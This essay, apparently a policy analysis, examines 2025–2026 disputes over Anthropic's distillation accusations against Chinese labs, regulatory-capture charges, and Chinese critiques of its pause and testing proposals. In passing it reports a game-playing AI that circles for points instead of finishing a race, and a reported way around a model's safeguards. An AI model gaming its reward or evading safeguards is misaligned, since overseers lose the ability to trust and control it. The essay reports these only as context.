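The accused companies said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not rebut the February accusation, according to She Zongming. Alibaba did not immediately comment in June but had denied wrongdoing by September. Silence isn't an admission, since lawyers might advise a company not to comment whether or not the accusation is true.

Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the state-owned Global Times. Tian attributed the June accusation to "technological hegemony anxiety" and called it an attempt to "kick away the ladder". He was describing one country keeping another down, whereas Ng had used almost the same image in 2023 for large companies keeping out small ones. SenseTime was among the companies Anthropic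 accused three months later.

The article also says that Anthropic uses litigation to protect its monopoly, but Anthropic had written to senators rather than suing Alibaba. Another Chinese critic later criticized Anthropic for that choice.

In July 2026 American officials threatened investigations and sanctions over claims that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called this "a classic case of hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere" (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The spokesperson said the accusations lacked evidence and a legal basis, and pointed out that Chinese models were coming out very soon after the American models they had supposedly copied. The short gap is weaker evidence against distillation than it sounds, because if MiniMax could switch to a new Claude within a day,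 a developer could distill a new American model and still release its own soon after.

The spokesperson also accused the United States of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. They may well have, but developers who publish a model's weights generally expect others to build on them. Anthropic, by contrast, objects to rivals using fake accounts and a service they had no permission to use.

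The ministry then said that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models, and that some large multinationals had called distillation a common technique. The original capture argument was about small American companies like these start-ups. If Washington blocked Chinese models, a start-up that relied on one would have to pay a lab like Anthropic or find another open model. The capture and hegemony arguments support each other here, because a measure against China also raises costs for small US firms.

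### "The evil of Anthropic"

The fullest Chinese response to the distillation accusations is *Anthropic之恶* ("The evil of Anthropic"), an essay Wang Hanxing (王汉星) wrote for the business account Dingjiao One (定焦One). TMTPost published the essay on September 18, 2026. Wang argues that Anthropic uses safety to protect its technical lead, profits and position in the industry.

Some of Wang's objections are good. All the counts come from Anthropic's own monitoring, and no independent party has checked them. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's outputs, so the most direct legal claim would be breach of contract. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic alleged violations of "corporate law", but the company had cited its terms of service and regional restrictions. Wang asks why Anthropic went to Congress and the public first, instead of to a court that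 would demand evidence.

He goes too far when he says nobody can prove or disprove distillation. Account records can show who sent the requests, and an outside auditor could examine those records. It is harder to show how much the answers improved a rival's model.

Wang's evidence about motive is mostly timing. Anthropic's valuation passed $1 trillion on a private trading platform soon after the February accusation. It filed confidentially for a stock-market listing on June 1, nine days before its letter about Alibaba, and published the September report while preparing to list. But when a company spends most of a year preparing to list, almost anything it does in that time can look suspiciously timed. The accusations could also have put investors off. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings, told Osmonbekov that they might make Anthropic look strategically important, but might also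 raise worries about profits by making its lead look easy to copy. He thought the worries about profits would dominate.

Wang quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips that Anthropic wants to keep from China. He also quotes an open letter that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies signed in July, and uses both to show that American industry accepts distillation. But by Wang's own account the letter distinguishes distillation from illegal extraction, and Huang said companies should answer for breaking contracts and privacy rules. Anthropic makes much the same distinction, and calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method".

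In a July column on Phoenix's website, She Zongming wrote that Elon Musk had expressed mock amazement in February that the Chinese labs dared to steal what Anthropic had "stolen" from human developers. Musk runs a competing AI business, and his joke presupposes that the Chinese labs were stealing, which the Ministry of Commerce would not concede.

She Zongming connects the joke to a lawsuit by book authors, which Wang describes at more length. Court documents showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. In June 2025 a judge ruled that training on the books in the case was fair use, but did not extend this to downloading and keeping pirated copies for a permanent library. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion without admitting fault. The parallel is uncomfortable because both disputes are mainly about how a company obtained its training data, though Anthropic's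 record doesn't make its accusations false.

Wang ends with the Carterfone, a device that connected two-way radios to the American telephone network. AT&T prohibited it, saying it had to protect the network, until the Federal Communications Commission ruled in 1968 that the device did no harm. The comparison is imperfect, because the Carterfone's inventor wasn't using AT&T's network to build a rival one. But it does suggest a sensible remedy, which is to have a public body examine a company's safety claim and decide whether it is true, as the commission did.

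The essay is closer to Ng's version of the capture argument than to the ministry's accusation of hegemony. Wang objects to a company that wants regulators to protect it from competitors, but he acknowledges that loss of control over AI is a real concern. Unlike the Beijing Cultural Review's editors, he treats talk of safety as the company's main way of getting that protection.

### From small rivals to Chinese rivals

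The 2023 capture argument was about company size, and an exemption for small developers would have addressed much of it. Export controls depend on nationality, so such an exemption would not help Chinese developers. A Chinese team of five would face the same chip restrictions as Alibaba. An American start-up of any size is exempt, and may even benefit if chips that would have gone to China become available at home.

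Motive is also easier to establish, because Amodei and Lehane wrote openly in 2025 that they wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, whereas critics in 2023 had to infer that Altman wanted to hold back competitors. But capture, as Carpenter and Moss define it, also requires an industry to move policy away from the public interest. American officials answer to the American public, and they may think that a lead over China serves it. The policy could therefore be legitimate at home and still be an exercise of American dominance abroad. The labs' requests are much better evidence for the hegemony argument than for the capture argument.

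There is also little evidence that the labs got what they asked for. The US government first restricted advanced chips in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Lehane asked the government to keep a revised version of the Biden administration's three-tier export rule, but Trump cancelled the rule days before it was due to take effect. A year after asking for tighter chip controls, Amodei said at Davos that the decision to sell advanced chips to China was crazy. In June 2026, the month of the Alibaba letter, the government put export controls on Anthropic's own models. According to Tech Policy Press (2026), officials first wanted a guarantee that nobody could get around the models' safeguards, which security experts said might be impossible, and did not lift the controls until June 30.

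The labs may have had more influence on policy about distillation. An administration memo in April 2026 called unauthorised distillation by Chinese companies "unacceptable", two months after Anthropic's first accusation. OpenAI had been complaining about the practice since early 2025, so the labs probably helped to put it on the agenda, although the administration had not issued a rule at that point.

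### The security reasons

The labs' interests don't settle whether Chinese models are dangerous. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's own submission to the White House in March 2025 focused on how readily R1 gave out information about biological weapons. Anthropic also argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It says it found that copying general reasoning can make a model more useful for biological or cyber attacks, even if the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. This is plausible, because reasoning skills carry over between subjects, but again Anthropic published no measurements.

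The September report offers more concrete evidence that people working for China's military and police use Chinese AI services. One person, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, asked Moonshot's Kimi to judge from the footage of hundreds of cameras in Chengdu whether someone was behaving abnormally. Engineers building a case management system for a city's police used DeepSeek to develop a tool that compares people's movements with police records. Anthropic says it saw both conversations because the Chinese companies had secretly forwarded them to Claude. Wang cites Anthropic's detailed descriptions of users' conversations as a reason to worry about privacy, but leaves out what these users were doing.

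These cases support Anthropic's refusal to serve companies under Chinese control more than a general restriction on Chinese models. Police and armies in other countries also use AI for surveillance, and an American model without safeguards could help someone make a pathogen as much as a Chinese one could. A rule requiring tests and safeguards for every sufficiently capable model would address that danger wherever the developer was based. Chip controls address a different worry, that China's government will have AI as powerful as America's, which would remain even if every Chinese model had excellent safeguards.

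## From October 2025: A White House official's capture charge against Anthropic

The Trump administration took up the capture argument in 2025. In February Vice President JD Vance suggested in Paris that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls. In October David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. Chinese writers could now quote an American official against Anthropic, though he also wanted the United States to dominate AI.

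### Clark's essay and Sacks's reply

On October 13, 2025, Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who then led its policy work, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who is frightened by shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. He argued that people who look closely at AI instead find a "real and mysterious creature".

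One reason for his fear was an experiment that he and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, described in 2016. An AI program playing a boat-racing game never finished the race because it could score more by repeatedly circling back to the same target, setting the boat on fire each time. Clark thought that a language model trained to be helpful had the same problem, since its developers also reward something that only roughly matches what they want. He was also afraid because AI systems were beginning to write parts of the tools used to build their successors.

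Clark wanted the public to force companies like his to publish data on jobs, users' mental health and misbehaving models. He did not ask for licences or for limits on open-weight models. But one passage fits the capture argument, where he wrote that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" and that people should have policy ideas ready for it. Campaigners for most causes think like this, but it shows he had considered how alarm could change the law.

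The next day Sacks replied on X. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

According to The Decoder, Clark found this "perplexing" because Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that the investor Reid Hoffman also defended the company.

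It is hard to prove whether Clark was sincere. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". That is one journalist's impression, but Sacks's post offered no evidence that they were faking it. Albergotti also quotes the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who believed that Anthropic's staff were worried but called the company hypocritical for building the technology anyway.

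### The fight over state laws

The quarrel grew out of a dispute over whether American states should regulate AI at all. Congress can override state laws with a federal law, which lawyers call pre-emption. In 2025 the White House supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, arguing that 50 different sets of rules would cause chaos and slow innovation. Anthropic called the moratorium "too blunt", according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). The Senate voted it down 99 to 1.

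The White House had a reasonable point about costs, since a start-up that sells in every state might need a lawyer to read 50 laws. But the moratorium would also have blocked state laws that exempt start-ups. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) objected that the moratorium offered no federal standard to replace the state laws. He said he would prefer a single national rule but could not wait for Congress.

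Anthropic therefore supported SB 53, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom signed about two weeks before Sacks's post. Scott Wiener sponsored the bill. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's stricter SB 1047 a year earlier. SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols and protects employees who report dangers, but it does not require anyone to get official permission to release a model.

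### Whom SB 53 covers

The law's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using very large amounts of computing power. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, the bill also set up a public computing cluster to give researchers wider access to computing power, which seems at odds with a plan to keep newcomers out. Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of the revenue exemption. He told KQED, in *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition". He may have wanted the exemption partly to protect Anthropic's reputation, but start-ups still benefit from it.

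Sacks also claimed that start-ups were being damaged, but SB 53 did not take effect until 2026, so no start-up had to comply with it in October 2025. His post named no company that had been harmed and gave no figure for costs. Fear of future laws can put off investors before any law applies, but that argument would need evidence that investors had been put off and that SB 53 was the cause.

The record also doesn't support calling Anthropic "principally responsible" for the wave of state regulation. OpenAI had counted 781 state AI bills by March 2025, months before Anthropic endorsed SB 53. A June 2026 TMTPost article lists three state measures that Anthropic had helped advance: SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The first two targeted large developers. Some of the other state bills may well have burdened start-ups, but Anthropic's support for SB 53 doesn't make it responsible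 for them.

Amodei also argued that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic, because tens of thousands of them are its customers. This is true of start-ups that build apps on Claude, but less true of those that train competing models or give customers a free alternative. A rule could help Anthropic by hurting these competitors while leaving its customers alone, though SB 53 exempts both groups until they are large.

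A better case for capture would be that the law burdens Anthropic's large competitors more than Anthropic, though the sums are small for companies this big. Anthropic already published a safety policy, so a law requiring one would add little work, while a company of similar size without one would have to start writing it. In the version of the bill that Anthropic endorsed, the highest penalty was $10 million, about 0.14 percent of the $7 billion in annualised revenue that Amodei reported that October. The other large labs also didn't act as if the law would benefit them. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly, and OpenAI said only afterwards that it could "live with it".

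If anything, SB 53 fits the opposite worry, that AI companies obtain rules too weak to restrain them. Amodei told KQED that he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because its tests seemed too rigid. A critic could say that Anthropic helped replace a demanding bill with one that mostly requires it to publish documents. That critic would want a stricter law, the opposite of what Sacks was asking for.

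### Sacks as investor and official

Sacks was a venture capitalist as well as an official. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) attributes extensive AI and cryptocurrency investments to him and accuses him of steering policy to benefit the industry. The group campaigns against corporate influence in government and is not neutral, but the conflict of interest is real. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* joked that Sacks worried about every regulatory capture except his own.

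Regulatory capture can weaken rules as well as tighten them, so Sacks's investments are a reason for suspicion. But they don't prove capture, just as Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't prove his charge. The moratorium would have been better evidence against the White House if it had passed.

Sacks's view of China matters more for the hegemony argument. Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025) reports that eight days before his post about Anthropic, Sacks said on television that it was essential for the United States to dominate AI and called himself "a China hawk". Amodei replied to the capture charge by stressing that he shared the administration's aim of securing America's lead. He thought the real danger to that lead was selling chips to China, not a law in California. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 had also closed with a reference to "maintaining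 America's AI leadership".

Sacks and Amodei were therefore arguing about how the United States should stay ahead. An opponent of American dominance can quote either man as evidence that dominance is the aim, but Sacks made his charge of capture as part of a case for that dominance.

### A "DMV for AI"

When the argument resumed in August 2026, Anthropic wanted much more than transparency. In June, Amodei had called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release, with government power to block them. This made the capture charge more plausible than it had been in October 2025, because under his proposal developers would have to wait for approval to release those models.

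The dispute began on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, when the investor Gavin Baker said Amodei had predicted that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied this. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals were meant to slow frontier labs and favour smaller competitors, and Sacks replied on August 17 with a nine-point post.

In Yicai's long account of the exchange, Sacks cited George Stigler's theory and said, as evidence of capture, that Anthropic had hired former Biden officials, built a large government-affairs department and assembled a network of like-minded organisations. This shows that Anthropic had the means to influence policy, but it doesn't show that policy had moved away from the public interest. Stigler's theory also fits the case awkwardly, because it is about what an industry wants, and Yicai reports that Meta, Nvidia and others opposed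 Anthropic's approach.

Sacks compared a testing agency to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), where Americans wait in line for driving licences. He wrote that a "DMV for AI" would create long queues and handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints".

Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Kahn's example was San Francisco, which inspects its restaurants and still has more than 3,000. Kahn accepted that rules reduce the number of restaurants somewhat and that chains comply more easily than family businesses, but thought food-safety rules left the public better off. This is a good answer to anyone who treats every barrier as capture, but a weaker one on competition, because restaurants don't face the billion-dollar cost of a training run.

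Amodei drew his comparison with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft before they can carry passengers. Stigler's aviation example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which the United States later abolished while keeping the FAA's safety checks. An agency can therefore test for danger without deciding which companies may compete. Still, two companies make most of the world's large passenger jets, so a thriving, well-regulated industry may be very hard for new companies to enter. The main reason is probably the cost of designing a jet, as it probably is the cost of training models in AI.

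The worry about queues is fair, because Anthropic could sell its older models while it waited for approval of a new one, but a start-up with a single frontier model would have no older ones to sell. As with Altman's licensing proposal, an exemption for small developers would not help a start-up that had reached the frontier.

Sacks's argument about China was weaker. Kahn pointed out that some Chinese AI rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are already stricter than American ones. China's filing system mostly concerns content rather than catastrophic risk, so the constraints are different, but Chinese developers also face regulatory delays.

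### From "capture" to "monopoly" in Chinese

It is unclear how Chinese media covered the October 2025 exchange at the time. The earliest clear case of Chinese commentators using Sacks against Anthropic dates from June 2026, when Washington restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that Amazon had told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards, and that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down.

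Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reported this in *Fable下架，Anthropic自作自受？*, under a headline that translates roughly as "Fable taken down: did Anthropic bring it on itself? Building a monopoly under the banner of 'safety'". The short text attributes the accusation to Sacks. It says he thought that AI giants spread panic about doom and unemployment to cover up anti-competitive behaviour, and that politicians were now punishing them for it. The headline omits his name and states his opinion as fact.

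The news gave the headline little support, because a government that Anthropic had captured would hardly have taken the company's best models off the market. Sacks also did not favour such restrictions as policy. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that later that month, after the White House had also asked OpenAI to delay a model, he warned that limiting access to advanced models departed from Trump's strategy for winning the AI race.

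Even Chinese business outlets read the episode differently. TMTPost's article came out within days of Wallstreetcn's and drew almost the opposite conclusion. Rongzhong Finance (融中财经), the business account that wrote it, found it ironic that a company asking for regulation had become the first to suffer from it. It argued that "marketing" could not explain the warnings when rivals and respected scientists such as Hinton and Bengio were saying the same thing. The article also misdated Altman's 2023 request to the Senate to 2025.

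Sacks reappeared in September, when Amodei asked for an antitrust exemption so that labs could coordinate a slowdown. The headline of IT之家's *美国总统科技顾问委员会主席炮轰 OpenAI、Anthropic* (2026) said the labs should not seek regulatory protection in the name of slowing down. The table shows how four other Chinese items introduced Sacks.

| Chinese item | How it describes Sacks | His AI investments | His aim of American dominance |
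|---|---|---|---|
| Wallstreetcn, June 2026 | By name only | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Yicai, August 2026 | Podcast co-host and co-chair of the president's science and technology council | Not mentioned | Says he thought testing would hurt the US position in global AI competition |
| Phoenix, September 2026 | White House technology adviser and co-chair of the same council | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
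| Wallstreetcn, September 2026 | Well-known Silicon Valley investor | No holdings mentioned | Not mentioned |

Phoenix identified Sacks only as an official, and Wallstreetcn identified him only as an investor. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) called him an "AI investor and White House tech advisor" and explained that he defended light regulation as the way to keep American dominance. Of the Chinese outlets, Yicai came closest to reporting that aim, but it did not mention that he had named China as the rival.

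A short news item has little room for biography, and Kahn's column for American readers did not mention Sacks's investments either, so these omissions are not necessarily due to censorship or bias. They still make an interested party sound like a neutral witness. Chinese readers who knew that Sacks wanted to beat China might have asked why his account of Anthropic deserved more trust than Anthropic's account of Chinese companies.

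In September, Phoenix reported that Sacks was open to transparency and audit standards if the auditors were truly independent of AI companies. A year earlier, he had attacked Anthropic for supporting a similar kind of law, though this time he probably had a federal version in mind. Wallstreetcn's summary of what appears to be the same interview included his accusation that the labs were bargaining with the government, but left out the rules he would accept.

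## June to October 2026: Chinese analyses of Anthropic's proposals for regulation

In the first half of June 2026, Anthropic filed to go public, argued that the world should be able to pause AI development, called for mandatory tests of powerful models, and then took its two newest models offline because of a government order. Researchers at Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance published two papers about these events on WeChat and the centre's website. The English versions of both papers argue that Anthropic's proposals would serve its own business, though neither uses the term "regulatory capture". Huxiu made a similar argument in October, after an Anthropic draft bill leaked.

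### The option to pause

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark's *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published on June 4, is about the possibility that AI systems will design and build their own successors. Most of it is evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. In a test where models rewrite a small training program to make it run faster, the average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

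Favaro and Clark asked only for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models. A real pause would require several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to check that the others had stopped. Favaro and Clark admitted that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. They expected that Anthropic would pause if a reliable way of checking existed and other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

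Yao Xu and four colleagues discuss this proposal in Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). They introduce it as a call for the major labs to slow down or pause, and say Anthropic warned that self-improving AI could arrive within two years. Favaro and Clark gave no date. The closest thing to one is Clark's own estimate on X in May of a 60 percent chance by the end of 2028, which the Fudan team quotes elsewhere. The team also says that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to match the 52-fold speed-up, but Favaro and Clark gave that time for a 4-fold speed-up. Further on, the team accurately describes the conditions for a pause and notes that both the United States and China would have to take part.

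The same exaggeration had already appeared in Western coverage. In *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, a Fortune article that the Fudan team cites, Nolan (2026) wrote that Anthropic was urging a global pause and noted that the company was preparing to go public. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) was closer to the original, reporting that Anthropic thought a slowdown might benefit the world if the company's peers agreed to it and someone could enforce it.

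The Fudan team begins its argument about Anthropic's motive with the timing of the report. In late May, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. It filed confidentially for a stock-market listing on June 1, three days before it published the report. The team argues that a reputation for safety distinguishes Anthropic from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that the figures meant to show danger are also evidence to investors of Claude's capabilities.

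The point about the figures is right, but it would also apply to an honest lab, as would LeiTech's complaint about safety reports. Favaro and Clark played down some of their numbers, writing that an eightfold rise in code per engineer was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. A company concerned only with its share price might also have avoided telling investors that it would like someone to be able to stop its main product.

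On the other hand, the proposal required nothing of Anthropic before it listed, because nobody could verify a pause and so nobody could hold the company to its conditional offer. The Fudan team is also right that "we expect that we would" is not a firm commitment. It is less fair to Anthropic when it treats the launch of Fable 5 on June 9 as a contradiction, because Favaro and Clark had said that a pause by one lab alone would accomplish much less. But the launch doesn't show that Anthropic was sincere either, since a company in its position would have launched the model whether or not it meant what it said.

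The team also reports the view of unnamed analysts that a pause would immediately raise barriers to new companies. It would probably lower them, because the proposed pause is for developers at or near the frontier, and a company a year behind could keep training until it caught up. Favaro and Clark worried about this, writing that a slowdown might let "the least cautious actors catch up". If Anthropic were in the lead when a pause began, the pause would protect it from OpenAI and Google. It would protect Anthropic from newcomers only if it also stopped everyone below the frontier, which Favaro and Clark did not suggest.

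The proposal is also a poor example of American dominance, since it would work only if Chinese labs agreed to it and could check what American labs were doing. The Fudan team offers better evidence that Anthropic serves American power when it cites a Financial Times report that the company had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help with offensive cyber operations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* presumes that the targets are China and Iran. A Chinese reader has good reason to be wary of safety advice from a company that does this work, though that has no bearing on whether self-improving AI is dangerous.

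### Seven Western critics

To support its case, the Fudan team cites seven people from outside China. The table gives their views as the team reports them.

| Critic | Reported view | Interest in the matter | Use in the Fudan argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks, presidential adviser | Anthropic compares AI to nuclear weapons, goes on building it, and wants rules that would suppress cheaper open-source rivals | AI investor who wants light regulation and American dominance | Gives the capture argument an official source |
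| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Anthropic's policy is "fear-based marketing" | Runs Anthropic's main competitor, which was also preparing to list | Suggests that people inside the industry see through the warnings |
| Gary Marcus, AI specialist | The report is a "bait and switch", because faster programming under human oversight is not self-improvement | Known as a critic of the industry | Makes the danger seem distant |
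| Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | Physical limits slow self-improvement, and language models don't understand the physical world | Has long argued against extinction warnings and for open models | Makes the danger seem distant |
| Rob Enderle, technology consultant | A global pause is practically impossible | None obvious | Makes the proposal seem futile |
| Holger Mueller, industry analyst | Anthropic may want to freeze the market or to slow its competitors | None obvious | Raises doubts about motive |
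| Steven Murdoch, University College London | Anthropic defines safety narrowly and is flexible about national security work | None obvious | Moves the argument from profit to American power |

Of the seven opinions, only those of Sacks, Altman and Mueller question why Anthropic wants a pause, and Mueller's was a question rather than an accusation. The seven also don't form a single argument. Mueller suspects that Anthropic wants a pause to freeze the market. A pause can't do that if Enderle is right that no important country or company will join one. Anthropic might still have hoped it would, but the Fudan team uses both opinions without mentioning that Enderle's weakens Mueller's.

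Quoting Americans still helps a Chinese writer. A Chinese scholar who accuses an American company of selfishness may sound like an opponent, while an American official who makes the same accusation seems to be admitting something. People don't usually say things that hurt their own side unless they believe them. Courts use similar reasoning when they accept a statement as evidence because it damaged the person who made it.

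But Sacks and Altman are on Anthropic's side only in a contest between the United States and China. Altman competes with Anthropic in the American market and Sacks opposes it in Washington, so neither loses anything by attacking it. How much an accusation should persuade a reader depends on how much more likely the critic would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Anthropic's warnings are mainly marketing. If a competitor would call them marketing 90 percent of the time when they are and 80 percent of the time when they aren't, his accusation should raise the reader's estimate only to 53 percent. If a close ally of Anthropic would make the same accusation 50 percent of the time when it is true but only 5 percent of the time when it is false, hearing it from the ally should raise the estimate to 91 percent.

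These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why what a critic has to lose matters more than the critic's nationality. By the same test, some Chinese witnesses are more credible. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin signed a statement that would burden Chinese open-weight developers, which is better evidence of sincerity than a Chinese official's complaint about an American lab.

Critics' interests matter less when readers can check their reasons. For instance, Marcus is right that the report mostly documents faster engineering, and Favaro and Clark concede that people still choose the goals. But they think this may change, and Marcus's objection doesn't rule that out.

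The Fudan team tells readers that OpenAI is Anthropic's main competitor, but it identifies Sacks by his government posts and, like other Chinese accounts that year, doesn't mention his investments. A bigger problem is that the team quotes nobody who took the proposal seriously, so readers can't tell how widely other experts shared the criticism.

### Tests as a barrier to entry

About a week after the report on self-improvement, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, made a more specific request in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argued that laws requiring only transparency were no longer enough, and wanted a qualified third party to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of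 a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A government agency could do the testing itself or authorise and inspect private evaluators.

Yao Xu and Guo Borui responded on June 15 in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). They argue that Anthropic already pays for adversarial testing and compliance reviews under its own safety policy, so a law requiring such tests would cost it little more, while start-ups, universities and open-source developers would have to begin from nothing. The law would turn Anthropic's past spending on safety, which its competitors had been free not to match, into an advantage over them.

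This argument is a variation on Salop and Scheffman's theory of raising rivals' costs. In the usual version, a large firm can bear a new cost because of its size, whereas here a firm can bear it because it has already paid it. The reasoning works only for developers that the law would cover, and most of the developers Yao Xu and Guo Borui are concerned about would be exempt.

Anthropic (2026) published its legislative proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, together with the essay. The framework applies only to developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Amodei mentions a legislative proposal near the start of his essay, but Yao Xu and Guo Borui list only the essay and a company statement as sources. Someone who had read only the essay could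 reasonably think that computing power was the sole test.

The table applies the conditions to five invented developers.

| Invented developer | Training above 10²⁵ operations | Yearly AI revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University lab | No | None | $20 million | No |
| Open-source start-up with one very large model | Yes | $50 million | $300 million | No |
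| Company that sells apps built on other firms' models | No | $2 billion | $200 million | No |
| Heavily funded start-up that has not launched a product | Yes | None | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| Established frontier lab | Yes | $30 billion | $15 billion | Yes |

The exemption has also become more generous. In 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* suggested a revenue threshold of around $100 million for a law that would only have required transparency. A year later, Anthropic proposed much heavier duties and a threshold five times as high. A company trying to burden small competitors would more likely have lowered the threshold.

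Two weak points remain. The first is that the framework allows for a later threshold based on capabilities, because developers may learn to train dangerous models with less computing power. Depending on how lawmakers wrote it, that threshold could cover a small, efficient competitor like DeepSeek in early 2025. The second is the heavily funded start-up in the table. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED replied that a handful arguably could, since a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars. A start-up that spends $1 billion a year on research is not small by ordinary standards, but it may be the kind of newcomer that worries Anthropic.

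Yao Xu and Guo Borui also read the essay as an attempt to mend relations with the Trump administration. They point to Amodei's proposal to ban fully autonomous weapons only inside the United States. Amodei writes that there is a legitimate case for using these weapons against foreign adversaries, so the criticism is fair, but it leaves out his proposal that autonomous weapons in general be subject to courts, legislation and senior human commanders.

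The essay would be odd as flattery, because Amodei asks for safeguards against political favouritism and asks a government that had loosened chip controls to tighten them. He also mentions higher taxes on capital gains as a possible way to pay for a basic income.

Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies is much better evidence for the hegemony argument than his testing rule is. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, but members would have to reject AI-powered repression, so China's government would have to change how it rules before it could take part. The plan doesn't fit easily with Favaro and Clark's proposal, which requires Chinese labs to cooperate in a pause, because Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from those labs.

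### The order of June 12

On June 12, the US government used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

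The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way to get around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company replied that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop the release of new frontier models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Officials did not lift the restrictions until June 30.

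Rongzhong Finance, in an article for TMTPost, pointed to the irony of regulation hurting the company that had asked for it. It counted 72 hours from Fable's launch to its removal, and only 48 from Amodei's plea for regulation to the ban. The Fudan team that wrote about the pause made the same point by joking that perhaps President Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had read Anthropic's proposal closely and decided to act in time.

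The irony depends on treating two different kinds of regulation as one. Amodei wanted a law that applied to every developer above a threshold, with outside tests and protection against arbitrary decisions. The government used existing powers against one company, based on what Anthropic called verbal evidence, and restricted users by nationality. In its statement, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. TMTPost also describes the order as the first national restriction triggered by a safety accident, but the public evidence concerned a possible way around the safeguards, and Anthropic knew of no resulting harm.

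The order is strong evidence that Anthropic had not already captured the government, because officials acted against its wishes and damaged its sales while OpenAI's models stayed on the market. It is much weaker evidence against the Fudan papers' argument that Anthropic wants rules that would favour it later. A company can fail to influence the Commerce Department in June and still persuade Congress to pass a helpful law the following year.

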